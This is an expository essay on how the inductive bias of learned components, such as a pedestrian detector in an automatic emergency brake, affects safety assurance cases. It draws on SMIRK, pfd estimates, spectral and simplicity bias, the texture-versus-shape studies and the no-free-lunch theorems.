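# Inductive bias and the assurance of learned components in safety-critical cyber-physical systems

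## Learned components and what an assurance case must show

In a cyber-physical system, software senses and controls physical equipment, such as a car, an aircraft or a power grid. Many of these systems are safety-critical, meaning that a failure can injure people or damage property or the environment. For most of these systems' history, programmers wrote the software by hand. Some of it now consists of learned components, whose input-output behaviour comes from fitting a model to data. The neural network that finds pedestrians in a car's camera images is a typical example.

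In service, a learned component receives inputs that were not in its training data, and the data alone do not determine its outputs for them. Inductive bias is everything else that determines those outputs. A safety engineer must still make claims about them in an assurance case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence and stated assumptions, that a system is acceptably safe in a given use.

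### Where learned components sit, and why

Software that controls physical equipment runs in a loop, which *Safe AI* (Rueß and Burton, 2022) divides into sensing, planning and acting. Its example is an automatic emergency brake. The software first turns raw sensor readings into a model of the scene, including the position, outline and motion of each nearby car or cyclist. It then plans by choosing an action based on that model, and acts by carrying it out, in this case by applying the brakes. Slowing the car changes the scene, and the loop repeats.

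Learned components are used mostly for sensing. Planning usually remains conventional software, though some developers train planners by rewarding good outcomes over many trials. The US National Academies' committee report *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) reproduces a typical architecture for a self-driving car, whose perception subsystem has eight computer-vision components.

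Most perception components are trained by supervised learning. People collect examples, such as camera images, and label each with the right answer, such as "pedestrian", but nobody ever writes down what a pedestrian is. A training algorithm then adjusts the model's numerical parameters to reduce a loss function, which measures the model's errors on the examples. A large network has millions or billions of these parameters.

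For some tasks, nobody can write a complete specification. Salay and Czarnecki (2018), in *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software*, ask what the specification for recognising a pedestrian would be. It might begin with an upright body on two legs, then add clauses for wheelchairs, long coats, children on shoulders and people half hidden behind parked vans, and the list has no natural end. Salay and Czarnecki cite evidence that rules capture human categories like this one only in part, and that the rest has to come from examples. Bensalem, Cheng and colleagues (2023), in *What, Indeed, is an Achievable Provable Guarantee for Learning-Enabled Safety Critical Systems*, give two reasons for using machine learning in safety-critical applications: certain functions are impossible to program, and a learned model can do well on data it has not seen. A safety engineer then has to establish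 that the model does well on such data.

### How engineers assure hand-written software

A system counts as safe when its risk is below the level that society tolerates. Risk combines how often a harm occurs with how severe it is. Engineers start by identifying hazards, the events or states that could lead to harm. They rate the risk of each hazard, set a safety goal for it, and refine the goal into requirements for the system, then for its hardware and software, until each requirement is small enough to implement. ISO 26262, the main functional-safety standard for road vehicles, grades safety requirements from A to D, with D requiring the most rigorous development.

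One requirement for the hand-written program that controls the brakes might be that it sends a full-braking command within 50 milliseconds of receiving a collision warning. This requirement covers every possible warning, including those that no test will produce. To verify the program, a reviewer can check the code against the requirement line by line, a tester can derive test cases from it, and a tool can sometimes prove that the code meets it. The assurance case, which many standards call a safety case, then brings together the hazards, the goals, the links from each goal to the code, and the verification results. It also includes an argument that the lists of hazards and requirements are complete enough.

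Salay and Czarnecki describe ISO 26262 as relying on rigorous development to reduce the residual risk from software to an acceptable level. The standard lists 83 software methods for this purpose, from coding guidelines to integration tests, and measured error rates play a small part. It emphasizes verification and testing most, and both need something to check the code against.

### When the examples are the specification

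In a conventional design, each component has a written functional specification. The National Academies committee observes that a set of training examples serves as the specification for a learned component, and that this set is always incomplete. No project can collect every possible camera image, let alone every possible pairing of an image with a laser scan of the same scene.

Salay and Czarnecki argue that a written specification is valuable for safety because it covers a potentially infinite set of inputs. A training set gives the right answer only for its own members, and nobody can guarantee that those members represent all other inputs. Training also cannot replace verification. The algorithm produces a model that fits the examples by construction, as far as the model and the algorithm allow, so the fit is not an independent check.

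Salay and Czarnecki also estimated how many of the standard's verification and testing methods an engineer could still apply, weighting each method by how strongly the standard recommends it. If the model's internals are readable but there is no specification, 50 per cent of the verification methods and 52 per cent of the testing methods still apply. If there is a specification but the model is unreadable, the figures are 26 per cent for verification and 97 per cent for testing. A deep network that detects pedestrians has neither a full specification nor readable internals. The estimate does not cover that combination, so both sets of figures overstate how many of the methods apply to such a network.

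Written requirements can still cover part of what a learned component must do. Borg, Henriksson and colleagues (2022) built SMIRK, an open-source pedestrian emergency brake that runs in a driving simulator, and published a complete safety case for its learned component in *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe*. They identified two hazards. The first is that the brake misses a pedestrian, which is likely to be fatal, although the driver can still brake. The second is that it brakes for a "ghost", which can also be fatal, and the driver has no chance to counteract it. From the first hazard they derived a requirement that the component identify pedestrians in all valid scenarios once the radar estimates that an object is less than four seconds from collision.

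Engineers can make every term in that requirement precise except "pedestrian". Its meaning comes from images of eight computer-generated figures, and the developers trained the detector on three of them: a man in casual clothes, a woman in business-casual clothes and a man in business clothes. Borg and colleagues also wrote requirements for the data. The images had to show pedestrians at distances from 10 to 100 metres, at paces from standing still to running at 15 km/h, and from every angle from which the car's sensors could capture an upright person. A reader of the safety case can therefore trace the hazard through the requirement to the images.

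The path ends at the images, and no requirement connects them to the detector's output on an image outside the set. For such an image, according to the National Academies committee, safety depends on assuming a form of smoothness, so that an input between training examples gets a response between their labels. The committee adds that this smoothness is inherently difficult to achieve for some learning algorithms.

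### A pedestrian detector and its requirement

One example can illustrate most of the argument. A camera component must report a pedestrian ahead to an automatic emergency brake. The component is a neural network, and the program that applies the brake is hand-written. *From Failure to Alignment* (2026) uses the same division in its test case. The US standard of 2024 requires new light vehicles to detect pedestrians in daylight and darkness and to brake for them at speeds of up to 45 mph, according to the National Law Review's *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127*. In November 2026 the US regulator proposed moving the deadline from 2029 to 2031. Its administrator said that the technology had not progressed as much as expected (Perez, 2026, *Feds Want to Delay Critical Automatic Emergency Braking Tech in New Cars*).

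*Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) describes how engineers set requirements for a learned component. They take the safety requirements of the whole system, work out how the component could contribute to each hazard, and allocate requirements to it accordingly. Suppose this process limits the camera component to at most one miss in 10,000 demands, an illustrative figure that doesn't come from any standard or manufacturer.

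A demand here is one occasion on which a pedestrian is in the car's path and the braking system must be alerted. The input is a short run of images, and it matters a good deal whether the unit is the demand or the single image. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, count each call on a safety monitor, not each camera sample, as one classification. *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* (2025) describes an aircraft brake in which a network checks every image for a warning sign, and separate logic confirms the sign to the braking controller only after a set number of detections.

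SMIRK's targets are mostly per image. Its component may miss up to 7 per cent of pedestrians within 50 metres, and must reach an accuracy of 93 per cent within 80 metres. To compare the miss rate with a limit of one miss in 10,000 demands, suppose that a demand consists of five images, or half a second of SMIRK's video, and that the component misses only if it fails on all five. If errors on successive images were independent, a 7 per cent miss rate per image would give 0.07⁵, or about 1.7 misses per million demands, which is within the limit. If a pedestrian missed in one image were always missed in all five, the rate would stay at 7 per cent, which is 700 times the limit. The true rate lies between these figures because successive images share the same lighting and show the pedestrian in the same clothing, but it cannot be calculated from the per-image rate alone.

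False alarms need a separate limit, since a component that reported a pedestrian on every occasion would never miss one.

### Conditions, probabilities and tests

An operational design domain (ODD) is the stated set of conditions under which a system is meant to work. SMIRK's ODD is deliberately small: single-lane asphalt roads in open country, clear daylight with the sun overhead, a top speed of 70 km/h, no other traffic, and at most one pedestrian. The operational profile gives the probability that each input occurs in actual use, since an ODD doesn't specify how common its conditions are.

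With a profile in hand, an engineer can define the probability of failure on demand (pfd), the chance that the component answers wrongly on one input drawn from the operational profile. Bensalem and colleagues write it as a sum and identify it with the reliability measure of the same name in IEC 61508, the general functional-safety standard:

pfd = Σₓ OP(x) · 1[h(x) ≠ f(x)]

The sum runs over all possible inputs x. OP(x) is the probability of x under the operational profile, h(x) is the component's answer and f(x) is the right answer. The bracketed term equals 1 when the two answers differ and 0 when they agree. The pfd is therefore the total probability of the inputs the component gets wrong. For the pedestrian detector, the profile covers occasions when a pedestrian is ahead, and the requirement is pfd ≤ 0.0001.

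The detector's pfd depends on the profile. Suppose, for example, that it misses everyone who pushes a bicycle after dark and detects everyone else. If such people make up one demand in 5,000, the pfd is 0.0002, twice the limit. In a town where they make up one demand in 500, the same detector with the same parameters has a pfd of 0.002. Where they make up one demand in 20,000, the pfd is 0.00005, so the detector meets its requirement even though it still misses all of them.

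Engineers cannot evaluate the sum directly, because there are too many inputs and f is known only where somebody has established the right answer, so they estimate it by testing. A held-out test uses examples that played no part in training or selecting the model, and it gives a direct estimate of the pfd if those examples come from the operational profile. Often they come instead from the training distribution, the probability distribution from which engineers assume the training examples were drawn, and this can differ widely from the operational profile. SMIRK's developers generated most of their scenarios on a grid of four walking speeds, seven crossing angles and ten distances, with every combination equally frequent. No road has such a profile, so a score on that grid is not yet an estimate of the pfd.

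### The gap in reliability

In *Making Machine Learning Safer in High-Stakes Settings* (Frueh, 2025), George Pappas, an engineer at the University of Pennsylvania who chaired the National Academies committee, says that people in machine learning may be happy with a performance of 95 or 97 per cent. In safety-critical systems, he says, engineers would like errors of 10⁻⁹, or one in a billion.

Pappas attached no unit to either number. Accuracy in machine learning is usually measured per image or other single input, while safety standards often use failures per hour of operation, so the ratio of the two numbers is only a rough measure of the gap, though the gap is large by any measure. The illustrative limit of one miss in 10,000 is 500 times stricter than a 5 per cent error rate and 100,000 times looser than one in a billion. The committee considers the gap essentially impossible to bridge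 through statistical learning alone, and concludes that designers must build systems that tolerate substantial errors in perception. A second sensor or an attentive driver can catch some of the misses, so a system with a strict limit may be able to use a component with a looser one.

Even the modest limit requires more than a good score. An engineer can support a claim about how the hand-written brake program handles an untested warning by pointing to a requirement that covers it and to code that a reviewer has read. SMIRK's developers kept back three simulated figures for the final verification of their detector: a woman in business clothes, a construction worker and a child. Success with them would be evidence only about those three figures in the simulated scenes. On the road, the detector will have to recognise other people, so the assurance case must also justify claims about inputs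 that nobody tested.

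## What inductive bias is, and what it is not

Tom Mitchell's 1980 report *The Need for Biases in Learning Generalizations* gave the standard account of what determines a learner's answers on inputs outside its training data.

### Mitchell's definition

Mitchell wrote about programs that learn a concept from labelled examples. He called a rule a generalisation if it fits the examples and also gives answers for other inputs. Usually many rules fit every example, so agreement with the examples cannot single out one of them. Mitchell called this set of rules the version space. He defined bias, in a definition that Gordon and desJardins quote, as anything other than agreement with the training examples that leads a learner to pick one such rule over another.

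A later version of the definition is more exact, and Riddle (1999) gives it in a set of lecture notes. Write D for the training examples and L(x, D) for the answer that a learning algorithm L gives on input x after training on D. The inductive bias of L is any minimal set of assertions B such that, for every input x,

(B and D and x) logically imply L(x, D).

One cautious algorithm keeps every rule in its hypothesis class (the set of all rules it could return) that fits the examples, and answers only when all the remaining rules give the same answer. Its inductive bias B contains only the assertion that the hypothesis class includes the correct rule.

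This form suits an assurance case because it makes each answer the conclusion of an argument whose premises an engineer can list and challenge. But nobody can write out that list for a deep network. Engineers know such a network's bias from its design, a few theorems about simpler models, and experiments.

### Stopping distance at an unmeasured speed

Suppose a car under full braking decelerates at a constant 8 m/s², so it stops in v²/16 metres from a speed of v metres per second. Without the formula, a learner is given three measurements: 6.25 m at 10 m/s, 25 m at 20 m/s and 56.25 m at 30 m/s. It must predict the stopping distance at 24 m/s (about 86 km/h), which is well inside the range of the data.

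| Learner | What it assumes | Answer at 24 m/s | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quadratic fit | Distance is a quadratic function of speed | 36 m | none |
| Linear interpolation | Distance rises at a constant rate between neighbouring measurements | 37.5 m | 1.5 m too long |
| Nearest neighbour | Distance equals the one measured at the closest speed | 25 m | 11 m too short |

All three learners reproduce the measurements perfectly, so their training error is zero and they differ only in their bias. If the planning software uses the nearest-neighbour prediction and starts to brake 25 m from an obstacle, the car hits it at √(24² − 2 × 8 × 25), or about 13 m/s (48 km/h). Linear interpolation is also wrong, but it errs safely by overestimating the braking distance. The true curve bends upwards, so a straight line between two measurements lies above it at every speed in between. An engineer who knew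 that the curve bends upwards, but not its formula, could therefore defend linear interpolation for this use.

Many other curves fit as well. For any number c, the function

v²/16 + c(v − 10)(v − 20)(v − 30)

passes through all three points, since the added term is zero at each of them. At 24 m/s it equals 36 − 336c, which can be any number at all, depending on c. Without some assumption about the curve, the measurements do not rule out a single answer at 24 m/s.

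### Restriction and preference

A restriction bias limits which functions the hypothesis class contains. The quadratic fit works entirely by restriction, because exactly one quadratic passes through the three points. A preference bias determines which function the learner returns when several in its class fit the data. Linear interpolation can be described as a preference for the shortest continuous curve through the points. According to *How to Shift Bias*, Rendell drew the distinction in 1986 and used the terms exclusive and preferential bias. *Technical Note* points out that the decision-tree program C4.5 has a preference bias towards smaller trees.

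The two kinds of bias fail differently. Utgoff and Mitchell (1982), in *Acquisition of Appropriate Bias for Inductive Concept Learning*, warned that a learner with an unsuitable fixed language may be unable to describe a new concept, and therefore unable to learn it. More examples do not help in that case, but they can overcome a preference. *How to Shift Bias* proposes measuring the strength of a preference by the number of training examples needed to overcome it.

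Wilson (2025), in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, argues that restrictions are unnecessary and that a flexible class with a preference for simple functions does better. His running example is a polynomial with coefficients w₀, w₁, w₂ and so on, which the learner fits by minimising

error on the data + Σⱼ γʲwⱼ², with γ > 1.

The penalty grows with the order j, so the fit uses high-order terms only where they are needed to fit the data. Suppose the learner for stopping distances may return any cubic that fits the three measurements, and uses this penalty with γ = 2 to choose among them. It then predicts a distance within a millimetre of 36 m at 24 m/s, although its class also contains cubics that give 10 m or 100 m. Wilson compared a penalised polynomial of order 15 with a plain quadratic and a plain polynomial of order 15 on three regression problems. The penalised polynomial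 performed at least as well as the other two at every training set size.

In large networks, most of the inductive bias is preference. *You Can't Fight in Here! This is BBS!* (2026) argues that, for language models, the hard limits of the hypothesis space matter less than the soft constraints inside it. Hard limits do still exist, and *The Convergence Rate of Neural Networks for Learned Functions of Different Frequencies* (2019) shows that a two-layer network cannot represent certain simple functions if its units lack "bias terms" (constants added to each unit's input, unrelated to inductive bias). A safety engineer can identify a restriction from the design before training, but a preference usually shows only in the trained model's behaviour.

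### Where the bias of a deep network comes from

*A Primer on Bayesian Neural Networks* (2023) traces inductive bias to the architecture, the training algorithm and the manipulation of the training data. For the pedestrian detector, these three sources involve at least seven decisions.

The architecture determines which functions the network can represent and which it learns easily. A convolutional neural network (CNN) applies the same small filters at every position in an image, so a pattern learned at the left kerb should also produce a response at the right kerb. A vision transformer divides the image into patches and learns how to combine them, with no such rule built in. Wilson notes that sampling artefacts break this symmetry between positions in real CNNs, and that vision transformers can satisfy it more closely after training. Engineers should therefore check a restriction on the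 finished network, even if the design seems to guarantee it.

The activation function is the nonlinear step inside each unit. The common choice, ReLU, passes positive numbers through and replaces negative ones with zero, so the network as a whole computes a function made of linear pieces. Networks with smoother activation functions compute smoother functions.

Initialisation sets the parameters to random values before training, which already makes some functions more likely than others. *Neural networks are a priori biased towards Boolean functions with low entropy* (2019) examined networks that map strings of zeros and ones to a yes or a no. With random parameters, these networks tend to give almost all inputs the same answer, and extra ReLU layers strengthen the tendency. The paper offers some evidence that this starting point is also the main source of bias in the trained network, but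 it cites other work in which certain settings removed the tendency.

The optimiser is the algorithm that adjusts the parameters. When many parameter settings give zero training error, the optimiser's path determines which one training reaches. Gradient descent takes small steps in the direction that reduces the loss fastest. Adam, a popular variant, rescales the step for each parameter and can reach a different function when trained on the same data.

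The loss function determines which errors count most. Under the mean squared error, broad patterns dominate early training, according to *Binned Spectral Power Loss for Improved Prediction of Chaotic Systems* (2025), so the network learns them before the details. Developers also add penalty terms to the loss, like the one in Wilson's polynomial. *Softly Induced Functional Simplicity* (2026) lists such terms among the typical ways to create a soft bias.

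Augmentation adds altered copies of the training images, such as mirrored or blurred ones, and keeps the original labels. The engineer assumes that these labels are still correct, although the copies look like any other data. Mirroring a pedestrian doesn't change the correct label, but mirroring a "turn left" sign does.

Pretraining means starting from parameters already fitted to another dataset, usually a much larger one. A common starting point is CLIP, a family of models that OpenAI trained on images with captions. For the project building the detector, the earlier dataset is part of the inductive bias, because it influences the detector's outputs but is not in the training set that the assurance case describes.

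### Margins, frequencies and simple features

Researchers have measured the effects of these choices. The classic results date from 2017 to 2020, and later work has confirmed some and qualified others.

The most exact result is for straight-line boundaries. If one line separates two groups of points, infinitely many do, and the maximum-margin line is the one farthest from the nearest point. Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues proved in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data* (2017) that gradient descent on the usual logistic loss converges to this line, although the loss has no explicit term for the margin. Points on the correct side of the line still contribute a little loss, which shrinks exponentially as the margin grows. Eventually only the nearest points contribute noticeably, and each further step moves the boundary away from them.

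Convergence is slow. After t steps the remaining distance is proportional to about 1/log t, so halving it requires squaring the number of steps. Soudry and colleagues saw a similar pattern in a CNN trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. After 400 passes through the data, the training error was 0.07 per cent and the error on separate validation images was 9.1 per cent. After 4,000 passes, the training error was zero and the validation error was 8.9 per cent. The developer's choice of when to stop training is therefore also part of the bias. The theorem itself covers linear classifiers and a few restricted kinds of deep network. It does not hold for Adam or for losses that fall off much more slowly than an exponential.

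The best-known tendency of deep networks is spectral bias, which means that they learn slowly varying functions before rapidly varying ones. In *On the Spectral Bias of Neural Networks*, Rahaman, Baratin and colleagues (2018) trained a ReLU network with six layers of 256 units on 200 points from a sum of ten sine waves, with frequencies from 5 to 50. The network fitted the low frequencies first, even when the highest-frequency wave had ten times the amplitude of the lowest. Small random changes to the trained parameters damaged the high frequencies most.

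Later work supports this result beyond sine waves. *Spectral Bias in Practice* (Fridovich-Keil, 2021) found the bias in modern image classifiers. Changes that improved their accuracy on CIFAR-10 tended to raise the frequencies of the learned function overall, but lower them near the examples of each class. *On understanding and overcoming spectral biases of deep neural network learning methods* (2025) reports the same bias in high-dimensional problems and with optimisers other than gradient descent. The bias is partly good for safety, since a slowly varying function has some of the smoothness that the National Academies committee says safety depends on. But where the right answer changes abruptly, the network is slow to learn it.

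A third tendency can cause errors even on data just like the training data. Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020), in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, built images by placing a handwritten digit above a photograph of a vehicle. A zero always came with a car and a one with a truck, so either half was enough to identify the class. Four standard networks reached 100 per cent accuracy using the digit alone. Shuffling the vehicles at random hardly changed their outputs, although a network trained only on the vehicles got 95.4 per cent right. If the digit is there by accident, it is a shortcut, a feature that predicts the answer in the data without being the reason for it.

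In another experiment, Shah and colleagues used data in which a simple feature predicted the label 95 per cent of the time, while each of several more complex features predicted it every time. The networks still used only the simple feature and scored about 95 per cent on test data from the same distribution. Without that feature in the data, the same networks learned the complex ones and scored 100 per cent. Combining several networks did not solve the problem. These datasets were artificial, but *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks* (2023) found a related effect on real photographs, where the outputs of trained models depended on only a small part of the information in each image.

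*A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues, 2026) treats simplicity bias as a matter of degree. It models training as compression, in which a complex feature needs a longer description and is worth including only if it predicts enough additional labels. The model implies that networks move from simple shortcuts to complex features as the amount of data grows, and networks did so on a partly synthetic benchmark.

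In *A Modern Look at Simplicity Bias in Image Classification Tasks*, Chang, Wang and Sun (2025) measured simplicity bias in pretrained models as the ratio of a model's sensitivity to gradual changes across an image to its sensitivity to fine detail. A higher ratio means a stronger simplicity bias. Among CLIP models after further training, the ratio was 1.59 for ResNet-50, a widely used CNN, and 3.18 for a vision transformer. Replacing the ResNet's ReLU with a smoother activation function raised its ratio to 2.42. A stronger bias was associated with better accuracy on images unlike the training images, but with less resistance to deliberately misleading alterations.

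### The dispute over texture and shape

A widely cited but contested claim is that image classifiers trained on photographs rely more on texture than on shape. In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018) showed people and CNNs 1,280 images that combined the shape of one object with the texture of another, such as a cat with the skin of an elephant. The CNNs had been trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. Among answers that matched either the shape or the texture, people chose the shape 95.9 per cent of the time and ResNet-50 chose it 22.1 per cent of the time. The researchers then repainted the training photographs in the styles of random artworks, which made texture useless as a clue. ResNet-50 trained on the repainted images chose the shape 81 per cent of the time.

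Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025) objected to the design in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*. The texture filled the background as well as the object, and people answered by clicking on icons that were themselves outlines. A forced choice between two cues also does not measure how much a model needs either one in an ordinary picture. Burgert and colleagues instead removed one cue at a time. They disrupted local shape by cutting each image into a six-by-six grid and shuffling the pieces, and suppressed texture by smoothing away fine detail. The table gives the share of the original accuracy that remained.

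| Observer | Local shape disrupted | Texture suppressed |
|---|---|---|
| Humans | 76% | 98% |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 28% | 80% |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 62% | 87% |
| Vision transformer | 64% | 92% |
| CLIP vision transformer | 76% | 95% |

On this evidence, CNNs rely mainly on local shape. Burgert and colleagues also found that models for medical images relied more on colour, and models for aerial and satellite images relied more on texture.

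Jiang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Shape and Texture Reliance with Category-Separability-Calibrated Suppression*, reversed the conclusion again. Shuffling an image may destroy more of the information that distinguishes a cat from a dog than smoothing does, so they estimated how much each alteration reduced the differences between categories, and compared alterations that reduced them by similar amounts. All five CNNs they tested then lost more accuracy from blurring than from distorting shapes, which again suggests a reliance on texture. The question is still open, though, because they distorted shapes by warping the image instead of shuffling it, and their estimates depend on one set of image features.

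In Jiang and colleagues' tests, vision transformers generally withstood both kinds of damage better than CNNs. In Burgert and colleagues' table, however, a plain vision transformer is close to a ResNet-50 with modern training, and better training more than doubled the performance that the same ResNet-50 retained when local shapes in the images were disrupted. The training procedure may therefore explain much of the transformers' advantage. An assurance case would have little support if it argued from the type of network alone, for example that a detector recognises people by their outline because it is a transformer. The developers would have to measure their own detector on their own images.

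### Other meanings of "bias"

*AI Biases as Asymmetries* (2025) reviews the many things people mean when they call an AI system biased. Four related ideas are easy to confuse with inductive bias, partly because each can overlap with it.

In the bias-variance trade-off, statistical bias is a learner's average prediction for one input, taken over many training sets, minus the true value. Variance is the spread of those predictions around their average. The quadratic fit to the stopping distances has a strong inductive bias, but its statistical bias is zero as long as the measurement errors average out, because the true curve is quadratic. A penalty that shrinks coefficients is also an inductive bias, because it favours some curves over others before any data arrive. If it shortens every predicted distance by 4 per cent, it also creates a statistical bias of −1.44 m at 24 m/s, which developers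 may accept in return for lower variance.

Unrepresentative data are a fault in the sample, such as too few night scenes. In principle, an engineer can separate the effects of this fault from those of inductive bias by changing the data while keeping the training procedure fixed, and then doing the reverse. The texture result shows why this is difficult in practice. In ordinary photographs, cats have both the shape and the fur of cats, so a rule based on either cue fits the data, and the inductive bias determined which one ResNet-50 used. Training on repainted images, where only the shape rule fits, raised its shape choices from 22 to 81 per cent. Changing the data therefore changed the result, even though inductive bias had contributed to the original preference for texture.

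Social unfairness concerns who bears the errors, and an inductive bias can cause it. For example, a detector with a preference for simple features, such as an upright outline on two legs, could miss wheelchair users more often than other pedestrians even if the training set contains plenty of both. A developer can also use an inductive bias to make the detector fairer, by adding a penalty for unequal miss rates.

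One way to state an inductive bias is as a Bayesian prior, a probability distribution over possible functions chosen before seeing the data. A restriction gives the functions it excludes a prior probability of zero. Wilson stresses that the prior over functions is what matters, and that it can look quite different from the prior over parameters that a developer writes down. Random initialisation also assigns a probability to every function before training. But gradient descent and Adam can start from the same random parameters, use the same data and produce different functions. A prior over the starting parameters can't explain that difference, so a full description of the bias must include the optimiser.

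### Why a learner needs inductive bias

A learner needs inductive bias to classify new inputs, so the bias is not a defect to be removed. *Induction, Inductive Biases, and Infusing Knowledge into Learned Representations* (2020) reproduces a passage in which Mitchell concludes that a learner without inductive bias would classify new instances no better than a program that stored the training examples and looked them up. For every function that fits the training set and outputs "pedestrian" for an image outside it, another function outputs "no pedestrian" for that image and gives the same output as the first for all others. The functions that fit the data are therefore evenly divided between the two labels on every new image, and a learner with no basis for favouring some of these functions cannot choose a label.

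An inductive bias can be worse than none. *AI Biases as Asymmetries* points out that the version space includes at least one rule that gets every new case wrong. The stopping distances give a milder example. A lookup table has no entry for 24 m/s, so the planning software would have to fall back on a cautious value, such as the 56.25 m measured at 30 m/s. The nearest neighbour supplies 25 m, which is too short, and the car hits the obstacle. The cautious fallback also relies on an inductive bias, because it assumes that a slower car never needs more room to stop, but an engineer can defend that assumption from the physics of braking.

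## Why adding data does not remove inductive bias

More data cannot remove inductive bias because fitting a finite set of examples fixes a learner's outputs only for the inputs in that set, and the possible inputs far outnumber any set that a project can collect. A learned component still has to produce an output for any input it receives, so something other than agreement with the data must determine most of its possible outputs. By Mitchell's definition, that is its inductive bias.

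The second premise follows from counting the possible inputs. There are 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰, possible black-and-white images of just ten by ten pixels, so a billion examples would include fewer than one in 10²¹ of them. Most of those images are random noise, but a real camera has millions of pixels, and even the plausible street scenes it could record far outnumber the examples in any dataset.

New examples change a network's outputs for other inputs. Retraining the pedestrian detector on more night scenes may improve it on unrecorded night scenes, but only if the learner generalizes from the recorded scenes to the others, which depends on its bias. Similarly, a fourth measured stopping distance would rule out all but one of the cubic curves that fitted the first three, but infinitely many quartics would still fit all four. The remaining question is how much the bias matters once data are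 plentiful.

### Eight inputs and five labels

Suppose a detector receives only three yes-or-no features of an object: whether it is upright, whether it is moving and whether it is warm. There are 2³ = 8 possible inputs, and the features fully determine the right answer, so there is no noise. The training set contains the right answers for five inputs. The three missing inputs are all upright objects: one warm and still, one cold and moving, and one warm and moving.

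Each of the three could be a pedestrian (P) or not (N), so eight labellings agree with everything in the training set. The table compares two learners on them. Learner A labels all three objects as pedestrians, and learner B labels only the warm, moving one as a pedestrian.

| Right answers (warm and still, cold and moving, warm and moving) | A: number correct | B: number correct |
|---|---|---|
| P, P, P | 3 | 1 |
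| P, P, N | 2 | 0 |
| P, N, P | 2 | 2 |
| P, N, N | 1 | 1 |
| N, P, P | 2 | 2 |
| N, P, N | 1 | 1 |
| N, N, P | 1 | 3 |
| N, N, N | 0 | 2 |
| Average | 1.5 | 1.5 |

Averaged over the eight possible labellings, both learners label exactly half of the unseen inputs correctly, as would any other learner. For each unseen input, four labellings have P and four have N, so either answer is right in half of them. *The No-Free-Lunch Theorems of Supervised Learning* (Sterkenburg and Grünwald, 2021) has a similar example about bowls of oatmeal, with six labels instead of five.

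A sixth label would leave two unseen inputs and four possible labellings of them, and every learner would average one correct answer out of two across those labellings. A seventh would leave one unseen input and two labellings, and average accuracy would again be one half. Each label removes one input from the unseen set but does not change the average accuracy on the rest.

### The no-free-lunch theorems

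David Wolpert generalised this kind of counting in *The Lack of a Priori Distinctions Between Learning Algorithms* (1996). He judged learners by their off-training-set error, the error rate on inputs outside the training set. If each answer is scored simply as right or wrong, then for any two learning algorithms there are, loosely speaking, as many target functions on which the first has the lower expected error as on which the second does. Averaged uniformly over all targets, every algorithm has an error of one half when there are two labels. *No Free Lunch versus Occam's Razor in Supervised Learning* (2011) gives the general form for k labels as (k − 1)/k, which is 90 per cent for ten classes.

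Wolpert's best-known illustration compares cross-validation with anti-cross-validation. In cross-validation, developers hold back part of the training data, train several algorithms on the rest, and keep the algorithm that does best on the part held back. Anti-cross-validation follows the same steps but keeps the algorithm that does worst. By Wolpert's theorem, each method outperforms the other equally often over all possible targets.

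The result depends on the error measure. In a related working paper, Wolpert showed that some algorithms have an advantage under other measures, such as squared error. Under squared error, a learner that always predicts a mid-range stopping distance will beat one that predicts extremes, but this advantage comes from the error measure and involves no learning from the data.

The textbook version of the no-free-lunch theorem, in Shai Shalev-Shwartz and Shai Ben-David's *Understanding Machine Learning* (2014), concerns a worst-case target for each learner rather than an average over targets. If a learner receives m examples and there are at least 2m possible inputs, there is a noiseless task on which its error is at least 1/8 with probability at least 1/7, although another learner would solve the same task perfectly. Hirata's *No-free-lunch theorem for machine learning* (2025) provides a computer-checked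 proof.

The proof is short. Sutherland (2024), in *Lower Bounds; No Free Lunch*, sets it out in these steps:

1. Choose 2m inputs, make them equally likely, and label each by tossing a coin.
2. The m examples include at most m different inputs, so a new input is outside the training set with probability at least 1/2.
3. The label of an unseen input is independent of everything the learner received, so its answer is wrong half the time. The expected error, averaged over all coin tosses, is at least 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/4.
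4. If the average over labellings is at least 1/4, at least one particular labelling gives an expected error of at least 1/4. That labelling is the hard task.
5. Let p be the probability, over training sets for this task, that the error is at least 1/8. The error never exceeds 1, so 1/4 ≤ p × 1 + (1 − p) × 1/8, which gives p ≥ 1/7.

The hard task depends on the learner and on m. The theorem does not imply that one task is hard for every learner, or that a given learner fails on the same task for every m.

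Sutherland also proves a version for larger samples. Let d be the largest number of inputs that a hypothesis class can label in every possible way. For m greater than d/2, some noiseless task gives the learner an error above (d − 1)/32m with probability greater than 1/100. This lower bound falls slowly as the data grow. If d is one million, it takes about 312 million examples to bring the bound down to the pedestrian detector's illustrative limit of one miss in 10,000. The task in the proof gives one input most of the probability and spreads the rest thinly over the others, so the errors come from rare inputs that the sample missed.

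### How many examples smoothness requires

These theorems allow the right answers to jump arbitrarily from one input to the next. An engineer would normally assume some smoothness, as the National Academies committee does. If that is the only assumption, we can calculate how much data is needed.

We represent each input as d numbers between 0 and 1, and define the distance between two inputs as the largest difference between corresponding numbers. We assume that the right answer changes by at most L times this distance. The goal is to know the right answer to within ε for every input.

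An example at distance r from a new input fixes the answer there to within Lr on either side. Every possible input must therefore lie within ε/L of some example. If one did not, two functions could agree on all the examples, rise and fall from them at the maximum rate, and differ by more than 2ε at that input, so no single answer would be close enough to both. Each example thus covers a cube with sides of 2ε/L and a volume of (2ε/L)ᵈ. The whole space has a volume of 1, so the number of examples must be at least

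(L/2ε)ᵈ.

With L = 1 and ε = 0.05, the number of examples is 10 in one dimension and 10¹⁰ in ten dimensions. A street scene has at least ten dimensions: distance, walking speed, crossing angle, height, sun angle, rain, street lighting, clothing brightness, the car's speed and the share of the body hidden from view. Labelling 10¹⁰ examples at one per second would take about 317 years. Halving the tolerance ε would multiply the number of examples by 2¹⁰ = 1,024.

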